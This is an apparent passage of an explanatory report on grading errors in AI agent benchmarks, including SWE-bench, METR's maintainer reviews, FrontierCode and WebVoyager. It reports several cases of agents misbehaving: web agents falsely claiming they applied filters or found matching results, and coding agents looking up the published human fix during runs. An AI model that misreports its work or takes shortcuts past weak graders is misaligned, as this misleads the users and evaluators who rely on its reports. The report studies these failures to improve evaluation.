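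A benchmark's name no longer identifies the grader. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) report 60.1% for GPT-5.2 in a table headed "WebArena", but state in an appendix that they used WebArena Verified. The gap between that score and Surfer 2's 69.6% could come from the agents, the graders or the revised tasks. Even the name "WebArena Verified Hard" is ambiguous, because the subset has 137 tasks in the paper and 258 in ServiceNow's documentation.

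## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: unit tests as graders

SWE-bench grades a code change by running unit tests on it, regardless of how the code looks, because two programmers can fix the same bug with quite different code. For the same reason, asking for answers in a fixed format, as ServiceNow could do to make WebArena's grading exact, doesn't work for code changes.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. It kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. Discarding those that would not install or run left 2,294 tasks. The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and must produce a patch (a set of edits). The best model at launch, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

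The grader applies the agent's patch and runs two groups of tests, which the agent never sees. Fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and passed after the human fix, so they check whether the agent resolved the issue. Pass-to-pass tests passed before and after the human fix, so they check whether the agent's patch broke anything else. The agent succeeds only if every test in both groups passes.

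The grading is less strict than it sounds because most of the tests don't check whether the issue is fixed. The median task has 51 tests of existing behaviour, while 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test. The project's developers also wrote the fail-to-pass tests to check their own fix, not to separate good patches from bad ones among hundreds written by other people.

### How an incomplete fix passes

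One task involves PolyFit, a function in the charting library seaborn that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. The task is to make PolyFit handle missing data. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examines a patch by an IBM agent that removes the missing values from x and y separately, then stops with an error if the two lists have different lengths.

The original test has missing values in both x and y, so the lists stay equally long, the curve appears and the patch passes. If only x has missing values, the patched function stops with an error, although this is an ordinary case of the problem the user reported. A further test of this case catches the fault.

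Measuring test coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, would not necessarily reveal this weakness, because tests can execute every line of a patch and still miss the inputs that make the patch fail. The original test already runs the line that compares the two lengths, but with data that never triggers the error.

### UTBoost: adding the missing tests

Yu and colleagues automated the search for such gaps. They had GPT-4o find where a project's tests needed additions and write many versions of the new tests for each task. They then ran the new tests on the human fix and on the agents' patches that had passed the original tests. If a patch behaved differently from the human fix, two researchers examined the code and decided whether the original tests were at fault.

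They applied this to two subsets of SWE-bench. SWE-bench Lite has 300 of the more self-contained tasks, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 that human reviewers had screened. The original tests had let wrong patches through on 23 Lite tasks (7.7% of all Lite tasks) and 26 Verified tasks (5.2%). On those tasks, 170 of the 599 passing Lite patches and 92 of the 584 passing Verified patches were wrong.

Yu and colleagues also found a fault in the program that reads the test results. It could only reliably read results that fit on one line of the log. When a result spanned two lines, the program could record a comment such as "Regression for #9362" as the name of the test and miss the real one. Fixing this changed the list of required tests for more than half the tasks in both Lite and Verified, and exposed 64 wrong passes on Lite and 79 on Verified. Some of these patches also failed the new tests.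 Counting each patch once, the new tests and the fix together exposed 176 wrong passes on Lite and 169 on Verified.

After the corrections, 18 of 44 agents on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of 45 on the Verified one changed rank. The changes in score on Verified were small, with no agent losing more than 1.6 points. The leading agent there fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying it with the runner-up. Four agents had been tied at 40.6%, so a fraction of a point was enough to reorder them.

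Later papers quote these results in ways that are easy to misread. Zhu and colleagues write that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions are incorrect, but the original count is 11 of 45 positions, on Verified alone. Another paper credits UTBoost with improving the tests on only 10 Verified tasks, or 2%. That figure comes from running UTBoost's tests on a newer set of agents, whose patches failed those tests on fewer tasks.

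### How many passes are wrong?

UTBoost's count is a minimum, because UTBoost could find a gap only if GPT-4o generated a test for it and some agent had already passed the task. Two other studies of SWE-bench Verified found more errors.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) noticed that SWE-bench's grader runs only the test files changed in the original pull request. When they ran all of the project's tests on patches from three agents, 7.8% of the patches that had passed the grader failed. They then had a language model write tests to expose differences in behavior between an agent's patch and the human fix, and found such differences for 29.6% of the passing patches.

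A patch that behaves differently may still be correct, since an issue often allows more than one reasonable behaviour. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. One was supposed to stop the mathematics library SymPy from raising an error about imaginary coordinates when there were none. It switched off the check in the mode where this happened, so SymPy would also accept coordinates that really were imaginary. Extrapolating from the sample and adding the earlier failures, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of all passes were wrong.

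*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same first author as UTBoost, took a more adversarial approach. GPT-5 first wrote tests for code that the existing tests did not reach. A language model then wrote deliberately faulty patches that still passed, and the researchers used these patches to generate tests that would reject them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches by the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

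| Study of SWE-bench Verified | Agents | Passes judged wrong | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 45 | 169 patches | at most 1.6 points |
| Wang and colleagues, all project tests | 3 | 7.8% | 4.5 points on average |
| Wang and colleagues, with added tests | 3 | 11.0% (estimate) | about 6 points on average |
| SWE-ABS | 30 | 19.8% | 14.6 points on average |

The percentages are shares of the passes, whereas a false pass rate is the share of wrong patches that pass. If every rejected patch was wrong and every other verdict was right, 37.8% of the patches from the leading agent in the last row were wrong. That includes 16.6 percentage points that passed the original tests, for a false pass rate of about 44%. The same calculation with the 11% estimate gives roughly 13%.

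The higher figure is probably too high, because added tests can themselves be too strict. *SWE-ABS* found by manual inspection that tests on 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the human fix, and corrected them. Even with those tasks excluded, the new tests reject 1,683 passing patches, about 15%.

Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. One task asks for a change in how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. A new test uses a password that is not text, such as a number, and 25 patches fail because they don't convert it. This is a real defect, but the request, as *SWE-ABS* summarises it, contains no requirement about such passwords, and a patch that handles every ordinary password has arguably done what the user asked. The share of passes that count as wrong therefore depends partly on how much a fix should cover beyond the issue. Based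 on these studies, a reasonable estimate is between a tenth and a fifth.

### A screening aimed at the opposite error

*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that 93 software developers examined 1,699 of the original SWE-bench tasks, including their unit tests, with three developers labelling each task. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three found a serious problem.

The developers mainly judged whether the issue was too vague and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. They could use a free-text field to mention tests that were easy to game, but they did not rate every task for tests that were too weak. To pass one task they reviewed, an agent had to reproduce the exact wording of a warning, which the project's own developers had settled on in a discussion the agent couldn't see. The reviewing developers flagged 61.1% of tasks for potentially unfair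 tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% of tasks in all. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified.

The screening therefore removed many false fails but left most false passes. It may have raised the proportion of tasks with weak tests, since a test that checks very little is unlikely to reject a valid solution.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported.

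OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, gives the result: 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description. OpenAI divides them into three groups:

- **Narrow tests (35.5%)** require a particular implementation. On a task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests even start.
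- **Wide tests (18.8%)** check for behaviour that the agent was never asked to provide. One SymPy pull request fixed three issues and its tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.
- **Other flaws (5.1%)** fit neither description.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model found hard. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. Writing for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) had estimated a lower rate in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, with 5% to 10% of the full set invalid. They had checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved and found 14 invalid. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

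The February audit sampled hard tasks, so like the WebArena audits of rejected runs, it was bound to find mostly false fails. Tasks with tests that accept almost anything never entered the sample, because models pass them every time. The audit is strong evidence that the benchmark understated some agents' ability, but it couldn't measure how often incomplete fixes passed.

OpenAI's other reason for leaving the benchmark was contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the tasks and answers in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies over up to 15 turns, looking for details they could give only from memory. All three could reproduce the human fix or the wording of the issue for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a task's ID.

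Contamination makes the task invalid but isn't a grading error, because a fix the model recalls from training still works. The same is true when an agent looks up the published fix during the run.

When tests are overly strict, a contaminated model can pass tasks that an equally skilled but uncontaminated model fails. One Django task requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning on that task shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release history. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

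### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describe 1,865 harder tasks, of which 731 are public. The average human fix changes 107 lines in four files. To reduce contamination, the researchers used projects whose licences discourage companies from training on the code, along with private code bought from startups.

SWE-bench Pro also has safeguards against false fails. Each task comes with written requirements and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests will call. Human reviewers removed fail-to-pass tests that were irrelevant or too broad. As with Verified, these steps mainly protect against overly strict tests, and removing tests can leave part of a feature unchecked.

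In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter, using the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and these went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents with access to the code ran the tests and investigated the failures, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and together judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

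Of the four main types of flaw, only low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature, directly let incomplete work pass. They were the top label on 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks) in the agent-assisted review and 9.4% (about 69) in the engineers' review. The other three types were overly strict tests, instructions that leave out something the tests require, and instructions that point to the wrong behaviour, all of which mostly cause good work to fail.

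The reviewers' totals differ by 49 tasks, and their counts for the low-coverage category alone differ by 39. Weak tests seem harder to notice than strict ones, perhaps because a wrong solution that passes leaves no failed run to investigate. The reviews also covered only the flagged tasks, so the audit would have missed any weak tests on the other 445.

*SWE-ABS* suggests that lenient grading is common on SWE-bench Pro. On 150 public Pro tasks, each passed by at least one agent, its strengthened tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points. The drop was slightly larger than on Verified, although Pro's tasks are harder.

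### Why "broken" does not mean "inflated"

Most of the flaws identified in SWE-bench Pro push scores down, so the fact that 30% of the benchmark is broken does not mean its scores are 30% too high.

Datacurve, which built a rival benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each of 30 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. If these figures are the share of wrong patches that passed and the share of correct patches that failed, the tests understate the success rate of any agent that truly solves more than about 26% of tasks.

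However, those rates can't apply to the strongest models. If a grader passes only 76% of good patches and a smaller share of bad ones, no agent can score above 76%, yet OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This may be because thirty tasks are a small sample, or because the best models are better at guessing or remembering what a strict test requires.

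The 80.3% pass rate also means that many broken tasks can still be passed. The model passed about 587 tasks, but the engineers left only 482 unbroken, so it must have passed at least 105 that they considered broken, or at least 56 by the agent-assisted count. Some of these passes may be incomplete fixes that weak tests failed to catch. Others may be good solutions that happened to use the name the tests required, or that the model remembered.

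A lenient grader can't easily explain the rise itself either, because the tests were equally weak for the earlier models. Agents may have improved at writing code, at satisfying this kind of test or at recalling the answers, and the score alone can't distinguish between these. Part of the 57-point rise may also come from developers running the models with more generous settings, since Deng and colleagues list GPT-5 at 41.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 43.6% on the same public tasks, far above the 23.3% starting point.

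### What developers have used since

Between OpenAI's two audits, Pro became a common choice of benchmark. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, used it to track progress on a public dashboard (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 in April gave a Pro score with a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". It also reports that Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7 carried a similar warning about Verified, Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench.

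Companies have also begun using private tests. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", Anthropic used an internal test of autonomous coding, and the coding-tool company Cursor published results on its own CursorBench. Private tasks are less likely to leak into training data, but outsiders can't check whether the graders accept unfinished work.

Datacurve's DeepSWE is a public alternative, and Epoch AI now includes DeepSWE results in its charts. It has 113 tasks that its developers wrote from scratch, each with a hand-written grader that checks what the program does rather than how the agent built it. In Datacurve's own comparison, these graders accepted wrong solutions 0.3% of the time and rejected correct ones 1.1% of the time. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark for programs that write tests, needed tasks with reliable existing tests, so it used a language model audit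 followed by human review to screen out tests that were too weak or tied to one implementation. It kept 110 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks and 461 of SWE-bench Pro's 731.

Dropping the bad tasks from Pro would take less work than replacing the benchmark. But as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI published its findings without labels for individual tasks, so other developers cannot use its audit to recalculate their scores on the remaining tasks.

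## What project maintainers accept after the tests pass

A project's maintainers, the developers who look after it, may reject a patch even if it fixes the reported issue, for instance because it duplicates a function the project already has. They review each pull request and either merge it into the main code or ask for changes. METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, has twice compared test results with human review. It was trying to explain why experienced developers in one of its trials in early 2025 worked more slowly with AI, even though the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified.

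### A first trial with Claude 3.7 Sonnet

For METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent worked alone and never saw the tests that came with the human solution. It passed those tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR excluded several runs in which the agent found the human solution on GitHub.

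METR's staff then picked one run per task at random and had time to review 15 of them. They checked each for five kinds of problem, any of which would make the submission unfit to merge.

| Problem | Runs that failed the tests | Runs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Major parts without adequate tests | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
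| Formatting, style-check or typing errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other weaknesses in the code | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

None of the 15 was ready to merge, and each had at least three of the five problems. METR estimated that the four submissions that passed the tests needed an average of 26 minutes of repair, about a third of the time the original developers had taken to complete a whole task. For all 15, the estimate was 42 minutes.

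One task was to extract part of a string without splitting characters made of several parts, such as some emoji. The agent's function passed the 26 tests, and the reviewers judged it functionally identical to the human one. But the agent didn't use the library's existing function for counting such characters, added redundant type checks, and didn't provide adequate tests or documentation. The reviewers estimated that fixing these problems would take 15 minutes.

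The finding of zero mergeable patches is weaker evidence than it looks, because only four of the reviewed runs had passed the tests. Even if 40% of passing patches were good enough to merge, a sample of four would contain none of them 13% of the time. The reviewers were also METR staff who didn't maintain either project. The instructions told the agent to run the project's style checks and to include any scripts it used for testing, but didn't mention documentation. METR acknowledges that a longer prompt might have prevented some of these failures.

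### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison, this time with real maintainers and patches for SWE-bench Verified. Two maintainers of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one of the documentation tool Sphinx and one of the testing tool pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The tasks were much smaller than in the first trial, with human fixes changing about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 before.

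The maintainers worked on GitHub, in a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. They knew that some patches came from people and some from AI, but METR didn't tell them which. They either accepted a patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for each rejection. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. That made the standard more lenient than in the first trial, where all four passing runs were missing tests.

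Most of the patches had passed SWE-bench's tests. METR assumed the maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, so any valid patch that failed would make the merge rate too low. To check how often this happened, the maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 issues, and found one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. The sample was small and not random, and OpenAI's February audit had found many overly strict tests among the benchmark's hardest tasks. But correcting for the one-in-27 rate hardly changed METR's results.

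### Dividing by the human baseline

Reviewers disagree about code, so they sometimes reject even good patches. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them, so METR divides every merge rate by 0.68. If maintainers would accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%, meaning that it does half as well as the human patches. METR doesn't adjust the test scores, because every human patch passes the tests.

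On average, the test score was 24.2 points higher than the normalised merge rate and 34.9 points higher than the raw one. Between them, the two gaps show roughly what the underlying rates must have been. If *T* is the average test score and *M* the average raw merge rate, then

*T* − *M* = 34.9 and *T* − *M*/0.68 = 24.2

which gives a *T* of about 58% and an *M* of about 23%. So the maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. After the normalisation, the 40% becomes 58%, and the remaining 42% is what METR describes as "roughly half" of passing patches that maintainers would not merge.

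The division is a special case of the correction for an imperfect grader, here the maintainers. Their true pass rate is 0.68, and the method assumes that their false pass rate is zero. If they accepted one in ten of the patches that didn't deserve merging, about 51% of passing patches would be good enough to merge, instead of 58%.

The size of the human sample matters more. With 47 patches, the 95% interval for the baseline runs from about 54% to 80%, so the normalised gap could be anywhere from 16 to 29 points, which is still well above zero. METR leaves this uncertainty out of its calculations. Maintainers may also have recognised some patches that their own project had merged, which would raise the baseline and make the AI patches look worse by comparison.

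Many of the rejected human patches were nearly good enough to merge. The maintainers rated each patch's progress towards being mergeable, and about 85% of the human patches scored at least 80%. When METR counted every passing AI patch rated above 80% as a success, the raw gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8, so about a third of the gap came from patches that needed only finishing touches.

### False passes and stricter standards

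Whether a rejected patch is a false pass depends on the reason for rejecting it. METR asked the maintainers to choose between three:

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't resolve the issue or has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** it may resolve the issue, but damages something else in the project.
- **Code quality:** the code is verbose, for example, or ignores the project's standards.

A patch in the first group is a false pass, because SWE-bench is supposed to measure whether the agent resolved the issue. A patch in the second group is also a false pass, because the benchmark runs tests of existing behaviour to catch such damage. But a patch in the third group may resolve the issue completely. If it does, the pass was correct and the maintainer was applying a stricter standard. τ-bench's gated scores raised the same problem when agents made the right booking but misquoted the rules.

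The full gap between the test results and the maintainers' decisions is therefore too large an estimate of SWE-bench's grading error. The studies of SWE-bench Verified's tests suggest that between a tenth and a fifth of passes are wrong. If that holds for these patches, wrong passes would explain between a quarter and a half of the 42% shortfall, and the maintainers' stricter standards would explain most of the rest. This split is rough because those studies used other agents and more projects. The maintainers may also have missed some bugs, since they couldn't run the tests and METR had told them that the patches had passed an automated grader.

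Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches with faults in core functionality. The share of mergeable patches hardly rose from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, although many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models, but this didn't show in its test results. The review covered 61 passing patches from GPT-5 and 63 from Sonnet 4.5. METR also estimated the length of task that each model completes half the time. For GPT-5, the estimate was 39 minutes based on the tests but about 2 minutes based on the maintainers' verdicts. For Sonnet 4.5, it fell from 50 minutes to about 8.

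The two kinds of rejection also matter differently to someone deciding whether to use an agent. If a maintainer asks for a shorter function or a different name, the agent can probably supply it in the next round. A bug that the tests missed is harder to deal with because someone has to notice it first.

METR gave each agent one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers also lacked continuous integration, the tools that automatically run tests and style checks on every pull request. In normal work, an agent could use the results of these checks to fix formatting errors before a person looked at the code. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable patches, and expects that better prompting would solve many of the quality problems.

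The results also come from only three of SWE-bench Verified's 12 projects, and the normalised gap varied from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so it is impossible to tell from the data whether the project or the reviewer was unusually strict.

### Is the gap growing?

Test scores also rose faster than merge rates, by 9.6 points a year on the normalised scale. The evidence for this is much weaker, as METR says. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is significant only at the 10% level. When the analysis includes only models that led the field when they came out, which removes GPT-5, the difference falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

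Even a firm result would not mean that code quality was falling behind, because the gap also grows when more patches pass and maintainers accept the same proportion of them. METR's raw and normalised trends together imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year. If maintainers had accepted 58% of every model's passing patches, the proportion after normalisation, merge rates would have risen by about 16 points a year and the gap would have grown by 12. The measured growth was slightly lower, at 9.6 points a year, so the figures are compatible with passing patches that stayed about as mergeable as before or became a little more so.

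### FrontierCode: mergeability as the success check

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark that tries to grade directly whether code is good enough to merge. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task.

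Some criteria are blockers, faults that would make the maintainer refuse the patch. They work as a gate, so a patch that fails one scores zero. Any other patch gets a weighted share of the points in the rubric. The grader combines several methods:

- Hidden tests check whether the patch works, and shell commands run the project's build and style checks.
- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they have to fail. A test that passes before the fix can't detect the bug.
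- Limits on files and changed lines catch patches that alter more than they need to.
- An LLM judge reviews matters such as readability and the project's conventions.

Another language model can rewrite the hidden tests to fit the agent's choices, so that a good patch doesn't fail because of a function's name. This should prevent many of the false failures that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. But the model may also edit the application code, and could accidentally repair a faulty patch before the tests run.

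The task authors tested the grader by trying to pass with a deliberately incomplete solution and by writing valid solutions that differed from the reference, to see whether it would reject them. Lu and colleagues report a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's, but elsewhere in the same post they report 81% fewer misclassifications, which would also include valid solutions that were rejected. Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't easily check either claim.

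In one FrontierCode task, the agent has to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line of a long warning and sent the other lines straight to the error stream. The user sees the same text, but the patch fails a blocker and scores zero. The maintainer worries that if someone later changes where the function prints, the lines of a warning will end up in different places. The task's instructions do say to use the function for every warning message. Still, a zero on FrontierCode can mean either that the code doesn't work or that it works but the maintainer wouldn't accept it.

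At launch in June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on Main, the set of the 100 hardest tasks, and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The newsletter Import AI (2026) called the benchmark "reassuringly hard" and guessed it might last a year. By October, the best score on the revised version 1.1 was 54.6%, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder successor.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 (Main) | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
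|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the percentages are average rubric scores. Cognition separately reports the share of patches that pass. Because a failed patch scores zero and no patch can score more than 100%, the share that pass must be at least as high as the average score. Opus 5.5 therefore cleared every blocker in at least 45.5% of its attempts on version 2.0.

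Several changes could explain the drop from one version to the next. Version 2.0's reference solutions change 89% more lines, and its tasks have 43% more blockers. Some of the new criteria cover what Cognition calls thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the instructions mention only one place. Like the Django password tests in *SWE-ABS*, these criteria require the agent to go beyond the literal request, but FrontierCode requires this only where the agent could have inferred the requirement from the instructions and the existing code.

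The standard may even be higher than the projects' own. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers had found subtle faults in the merged version. Unlike METR, Cognition also doesn't divide the scores by a human baseline. Opus 5.5's 45.5% therefore can't be compared with the roughly 33% that METR's five models averaged after normalisation, or used to measure how much agents have improved since that study.

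Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since Cognition published these scores. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated November 9. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "cleaner code style"; maintainers had marked GPT-5 down partly for its code style.

Cognition has a commercial interest in the ranking because SWE-2 is its own model. But among the eight models Cognition compared, SWE-2 fell from third on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0. Cognition made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 further training, according to *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). SWE-2's lead over Kimi K3 was 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one. If Cognition had merely trained SWE-2 to satisfy the old criteria, that lead should have shrunk when the criteria changed.

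## WebVoyager: a model judge that passes failed browsing sessions

FrontierCode uses a language model for only some of its checks, but WebVoyager uses one for all of its grading. The benchmark has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, such as finding a hotel in Bali with free WiFi and air conditioning. Many hotels fit that request and the listings keep changing, so a grader can't simply match the agent's answer against a fixed text.

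*WebVoyager* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, used human grading as its main measure, and the graders had every screenshot and action from a run. To save labour, the researchers also tried an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-4V, which received only the task, the agent's final answer and the last screenshots of the run. Without the list of clicks and typed text, the judge couldn't tell whether the agent had applied a filter unless one of those screenshots showed it.

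On 300 tasks, the judge agreed with the human graders 85.3% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another, so it looked like a safe substitute for them.

### How a false claim of success gets through

Agents sometimes report things they did not do or find, and the judge reads those reports as part of the evidence. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) names this as a main reason for the judge's false passes. In one example, an agent called Browser Use had to find Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan. Its answer said the cars were "near Kentwood" but listed some in Kenosha, Wisconsin, and Murrieta, California. In another, the agent presented a job as the most recent one without having sorted the listings by date. The judge has no record of the agent's clicks, which would have shown that it skipped this step.

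The judge agreed with human graders less often as runs grew longer, and runs by OpenAI's browsing agent Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots. Across five agents, agreement was 73.9% when the judge used GPT-4o and 78.7% when it used the reasoning model o4-mini, both well below the original 85.3%.

### Two benchmarks, 90% and 61%

In early 2025, developers reported success rates of around 90% on WebVoyager. OpenAI reported 87% for Operator, and *WebSight* (2025) lists 89.1% for Browser Use. Xue and colleagues then built Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 websites, and had at least two people grade every run. Operator scored highest at 61.3%, followed by Claude Computer Use 3.7 at 56.3%. The other four agents, including Browser Use at 30.0%, scored between 28% and 31%.

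The lenient judge is only part of the explanation, because the tasks also differ. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple agent that searches Google, opens one of the results and looks for the answer there. By human grading, it solved 51% of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks, and 3% of the hardest ones. In the main comparison, they told the agents not to use Google, which ruled out this shortcut.

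It isn't clear who graded the 90% scores. Xue and colleagues say that WebVoyager's automatic judge graded Browser Use. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) says that Browser Use's developers used human graders, and that most commercial developers did not reveal their method. If people graded Browser Use, the judge's leniency can't explain its 89.1%. Copied scores add to the confusion. *WebSight* gives Operator 61.0% on WebVoyager, far below OpenAI's 87% but very close to Operator's score on Online-Mind2Web.

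Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, stayed closer to the original tasks. They found that about 15% of those tasks asked for well-known facts, such as the men's 100-metre record, which a model could answer without browsing. More than 75 tasks contained fixed dates, many of them now past. On a revised set of 535 tasks with human grading, Operator scored 68.6%, 18 points below OpenAI's figure. The grading may explain part of the drop, but Akkil and colleagues also replaced easy tasks and counted a task as failed if the agent completed it on a website other than the one named.

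Rosset and colleagues separated the two causes better by regrading recorded runs with their own stricter grader, the Universal Verifier.

| Agent | WebVoyager, original judge | WebVoyager, Universal Verifier | Online-Mind2Web, Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5 agent | 90.6% | 71.0% | 48.6% |

The first two columns differ only in the grader, and the last two differ only in the tasks. The stricter grader lowers the GPT-5 agent's score by about 20 points, and the harder tasks lower it by another 22. For Fara-7B, the drops are 37 and 22 points. The Universal Verifier also rejects some good runs, so the original judge overstates success by less than these drops suggest.

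### WebJudge removes the agent's claims

Xue and colleagues designed a replacement called WebJudge, which works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the task and lists its key points, such as a price range or "lowest price".
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those rated 3 or higher.
3. The model gives a verdict based on the task, the key points, the chosen screenshots and the full action history.

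The instructions for the last step are strict. If the task asks for items between $25 and $200, a filter set to $0–$200 counts as a failure. Wrong or missing filters and sorting were common, making up 57.7% of Operator's errors. In one run, Operator searched for cars from 2001 to 2012 when the user wanted 2004 to 2012.

WebJudge never receives the agent's final answer. This keeps the answer's false claims out of the evidence and lets WebJudge grade agents that give no final answer. But it also means WebJudge can fail to notice when an agent finds the right page and then misreports it. A person who graded runs for Rosset and colleagues described an agent that found a list of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps on the transit authority's website but never gave the list to the user.

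With o4-mini as its underlying model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs. Its success rates differed from theirs by 3.8 points on average and were too low for all six agents. With GPT-4o, it overstated the success of all six, giving Operator 71.8% instead of 61.3%.

### How the Universal Verifier grades a run

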